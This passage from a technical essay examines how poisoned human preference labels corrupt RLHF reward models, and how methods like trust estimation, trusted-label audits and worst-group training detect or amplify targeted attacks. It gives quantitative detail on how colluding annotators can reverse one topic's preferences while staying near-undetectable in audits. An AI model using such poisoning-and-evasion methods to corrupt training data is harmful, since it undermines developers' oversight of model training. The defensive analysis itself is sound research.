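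To invert an adversary's labels, a method must identify the adversary. The likelihood alone is not enough, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged. TriTrust therefore starts with all rewards equal and all annotators equally trusted, so the first update follows the majority. In simulations with ten annotators, it found the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. With equal numbers it did about as well as chance, and with more adversaries it learned the reversed reward.

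The first update, though, follows the majority of votes, which can differ from the majority of annotators. In these simulations, adversaries reversed the honest odds, so each one cancelled exactly one honest annotator. Suppose instead that six honest annotators choose the better response 70% of the time and four adversaries never do. The better response gets only 42% of the votes, so the method starts in the wrong direction despite the honest majority. For a single preference, this happens once adversaries exceed 28.6% of annotators, which is the Huber threshold for anonymous votes.

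### Annotators who mislead in one group

A single trust value per annotator cannot represent someone who is honest on most topics and dishonest on one. In the running example, suppose the developer assigns comparisons to annotators at random, so about 5% of each person's work falls in the targeted group. To control 40% of the group's labels, the adversary needs 40% of the annotators. But each of them can choose the worse response in the targeted group and answer honestly on the other 95% or so of their comparisons.

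Annotators who reverse the odds only in a targeted group have almost normal overall records. An honest annotator chooses the better response 70% of the time and a corrupt one 66.5%. Even if the developer knew the better response in every pair, they would need nearly 700 judgements per person for this gap to reach two standard errors. Six would be enough for an annotator who reverses the odds everywhere. Test questions do not help unless some come from the targeted group.

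Estimating trust can give corrupt annotators more trust than honest ones. If the group has its own weight and data are unlimited, fitting the signed-trust model to this example gives the corrupt annotators a trust of 1 and the honest ones 0.91. The group's fitted win rate for the better response is about 40%, slightly worse than the 42% from ordinary fitting. The corrupt annotators get more trust because they behave like the honest ones outside the group and agree with the fitted preference inside it, which is reversed.

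Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work, but their simulations include an adversary who reversed the odds at random only 25% or 50% of the time. The method's trust in this annotator ended up near zero or slightly positive, so it did not invert the false labels.

Other annotator models either rule out the problem by assumption or fail to capture it. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, let raters differ in how strongly they prefer the better item, but their guarantee assumes that every rater is more likely than not to prefer the better item in every pair. Shejole and colleagues also tested BARP, which gives each evaluator a bias towards items from a certain group. In reward-model data, both responses answer the same prompt, so a bias attached to the prompt's topic would apply equally to both and cancel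 out.

A better approach is to look at each annotator's votes within the group. Suppose everyone judges five of the group's comparisons, and A is the better response in each. The corrupt 40% never vote for A. An honest annotator votes for A three or four times on average, and has only a 0.24% chance of never doing so. The annotators therefore form two clusters, and the larger one gives the correct preference even though most of the votes are for B. The adversaries could hide by voting for A 30% of the time, as honest people with the opposite preference would, but A would then win 54% of all votes.

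Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, work out how much such batches help. Each source supplies k observations, and a fraction ε of the sources is adversarial and may see the honest data first. Honest sources may differ from the target distribution by up to v. The best achievable error is then of order

v + ε/√k.

Adding sources cannot reduce this error, but collecting more observations from each source reduces its second part. An adversary must keep each false batch within the range of chance variation among honest batches, and that range narrows as k grows. Differences between honest people, measured by v, do not average out in the worst case.

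For example, suppose 200 annotators each judge 25 of the group's comparisons, and ten of them always choose the worse response. Simple counting is then wrong by 3.5 percentage points, but the lower bound does not rule out a method with an error below one point. The proof that an algorithm attains the optimal order covers only ε below 1/900, although Qiao and Valiant say this limit can be relaxed slightly.

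The general algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, a problem that *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) addresses. This growth is not an obstacle for a single preference with two outcomes. It is harder to get the required number of judgements from each person in every group that an adversary might target.

### Trusted labels

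A small trusted sample can identify the right answer when the majority of the data cannot. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call this the semi-verified model. The learner has a large dataset, of which only a fraction α comes from the distribution of interest, and a few points verified to come from that distribution. The paper links this model to list-decodable learning, in which the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified points.

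The list has two entries for the targeted group, one in which annotators prefer response A 70% of the time and one in which they prefer it 30% of the time. Suppose trusted annotators who share the group's preferences judge some of its comparisons, and the developer accepts the majority verdict. The table gives the smallest odd number of labels that keeps the chance of a wrong verdict below a given level. The other columns give the size of the random sample of the whole dataset needed to include that many labels from the group on average.

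| Accepted error | Trusted labels from the group | Random sample, w = 5% | Random sample, w = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 180 | 1,800 |
| 5% | 17 | 340 | 3,400 |
| 1% | 31 | 620 | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 55 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

The developer can save labels by collecting them one at a time and stopping once one response has a large enough lead. Stopping at a lead of six votes gives an error of 0.6% and takes about 15 labels on average. Less clear preferences need more labels. For an error of 1%, identifying the preferred response takes five labels when the split is 90% to 10%, and about 540 when it is 55% to 45%.

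A random audit of 100 comparisons would include only about five from the group in the running example, and a majority of five is wrong 16% of the time. The audit would do even worse if the developer did not examine the group separately. At p = 0.7, an auditor who judges clean data again contradicts 42% of the labels, because two honest people disagree that often. The attack raises this to 58% inside the group, but only to 42.8% overall. The auditor would have to judge about 15,000 comparisons for the overall increase of 0.8 points to reach two standard errors. Inside the group, where the increase is larger, about 40 would be enough.

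A developer can therefore audit a known group with few labels, but needs many more to cover every possible target. With 200 groups of 0.5% each, 31 labels per group add up to 6,200, and an error rate of 1% per group still means about two wrong verdicts. The groups may also overlap, or the adversary may choose one that the developer has not thought of.

Trusted labels can go further if the learner also knows which judgements came from the same person. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider n items that each have a true yes-or-no value, such as whether the first of two responses is better. Every reviewer judges r randomly chosen items. A fraction α of reviewers is good, meaning that each of their answers is wrong independently with probability at most e, and the others may do anything. The learner can recover nearly all the values from a fixed number of verified ones, however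 large n is, if

α > 1/(2 − 2e)^r.

If good reviewers err 30% of the time and judge one item each, the fraction of good reviewers, α, must exceed 71.4%. The tolerable contamination is then 28.6%, which is again the Huber threshold. The limit on α falls to 51% with two items each and to 3.5% with ten. When α equals the limit, the bad reviewers can make every combination of answers equally common, so the dataset contains no information.

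This result is hard to use because the number of reviewers has to grow like n^r. For 1,000 items, that is on the order of a million reviewers when r = 2 and a billion when r = 3. The result also assumes that reviewers get their items at random, so it doesn't cover an adversary who reaches only one topic's annotators.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the model by proving that a learner can recover threshold functions from a crowd with an adversarial majority, provided the other workers' errors behave like Massart noise. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier semi-verified learners had large errors because the candidates on their lists were inaccurate, and that the best possible error rates were still unknown.

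### Giving more weight to the worst-fitted group

Group membership has a different use in methods meant to protect minorities. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the group's name to the prompt and minimise the average DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Draw a comparison and multiply its group's weight by the exponential of a constant times the loss, scaled up for small groups. Then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
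2. Update the language model, with the comparison's influence multiplied by its group's weight and again scaled up for small groups.

Groups that the model fits badly gain weight, however few comparisons they have. Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-fitted country and reduced the differences between countries. They used each country's most popular answer as the preferred response, which removed disagreement within countries. They did not test contaminated labels.

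Poisoned labels can make the reward model fit a group badly, so this method can give those labels more influence. In the running example with one shared weight, p = 70% in every group before the attack.

| False labels in the group | Group's recorded win rate | Shared win rate, ordinary training | Shared win rate, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 500 | 60% | 69.5% | 60% |
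| 1,000 | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 68% | 50% |

Worst-group training fits the entire dataset to the win rate recorded in the contaminated 5%, as long as most of that group's labels are correct. Once most are false, the contaminated group and the rest of the data have equal losses only when the model predicts a 50% win rate, so it has no preference between responses in any comparison. With 2,000 false labels, the contaminated group receives half the total weight, ten times its share of the data.

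If the model can distinguish the groups, the damage falls on the target again. In the earlier design with a shared weight and a penalised offset for the group, ordinary training gave the group a win rate of 48%. Worst-group training with the same penalty gives 33%, close to the recorded 30%, because the extra weight on the group's labels offsets most of the influence of the clean comparisons. Jagielski and colleagues also cite concurrent studies of attacks on models designed to satisfy fairness constraints.

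*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does not need group labels. It fits several reward models at once, each meant to represent one subpopulation, and then trains the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward among them. The paper motivates this method by proving that a single reward model cannot match a group with distinct preferences. The lower bound on the mismatch is proportional to 1 − w, so it is largest for small groups. In the paper's example, most annotators want positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. A language model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short.

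Separate reward models could contain an attack, since colluding annotators may end up with their own model and leave the others uncontaminated. But taking the minimum across models gives that model as much weight as any other, however few people it represents. If its rewards are the exact opposite of everyone else's, every gain for honest annotators lowers the adversaries' reward, so the method would settle on a compromise between the two groups.

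### Ignoring outliers in worst-case training

Group-robust training is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. *DORO* (2021) identifies sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause of this approach's instability. As *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes it, DORO sets aside the worst-fitting examples at each update and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. Unlike iterative trimming, this method needs no retraining and discards no example permanently.

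*Contextures* (2025) reports a test on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with four groups defined by race and sex. Worst-case training was unstable on the original data, and removing high-loss examples had a large effect. DORO was more accurate and more stable without that cleaning. The thesis also raises the objection that high-loss examples are not necessarily outliers.

That objection applies to the running example. With one shared weight, the model fits the 30,000 honest minority votes as badly as the 2,000 false labels, so setting aside 2% of the data would remove about 125 false labels and 1,875 honest ones. The targeted group's majority would still be wrong, so worst-group training would still end at 50%. DORO is better suited to clear comparisons, where few honest labels contradict the model.

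*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proposes two requirements for methods that combine distributional robustness with robustness to outliers. Such a method should reduce to ordinary distributionally robust training when there are no outliers, and to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift between training and test data. These requirements do not determine which badly fitting labels are outliers.

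### Disagreement or corruption

These methods rest on two conflicting interpretations of groups that deviate from the majority, and the same data can fit either one. Hölder-DPO treats the deviations as noise, while Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier crowdsourcing research that calls the idea of "one truth" a myth.

Suppose a group's labels favour response B by 70% to 30%, while every other group favours A by the same margin. Trimming the group's labels or sharing weights with the other groups restores its members' real preference if the labels are poisoned, but imposes a preference that most of its members reject if the labels are sincere. Worst-group training protects a sincere minority but amplifies a poisoned one. If poisoning and sincere disagreement are equally likely to produce these labels, a developer who thought beforehand that one such group in ten was poisoned should still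 think so after seeing them.

Trusted labels change the odds of poisoning. Each vote in A's lead among trusted members of the group multiplies those odds by 7/3, so a lead of six votes multiplies them by about 160. Annotator records can also help, for instance if the unusual votes come from a distinct cluster of people. But a cluster may also be a community with its own view, and its size does not show whether it is honest.

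One of Meister and Valiant's examples is a company that wants to learn students' preferences from a survey that did not record who was a student. Their theorem treats everyone else's answers as arbitrary, whether they come from sincere non-students or from an adversary. The verified answers determine whose preferences the learner recovers.

Choosing the trusted annotators partly decides whose preferences count. If the developer's staff share the majority's preference and judge 31 comparisons from a sincere minority group, they will conclude with 99% probability that the group's labels are poisoned.
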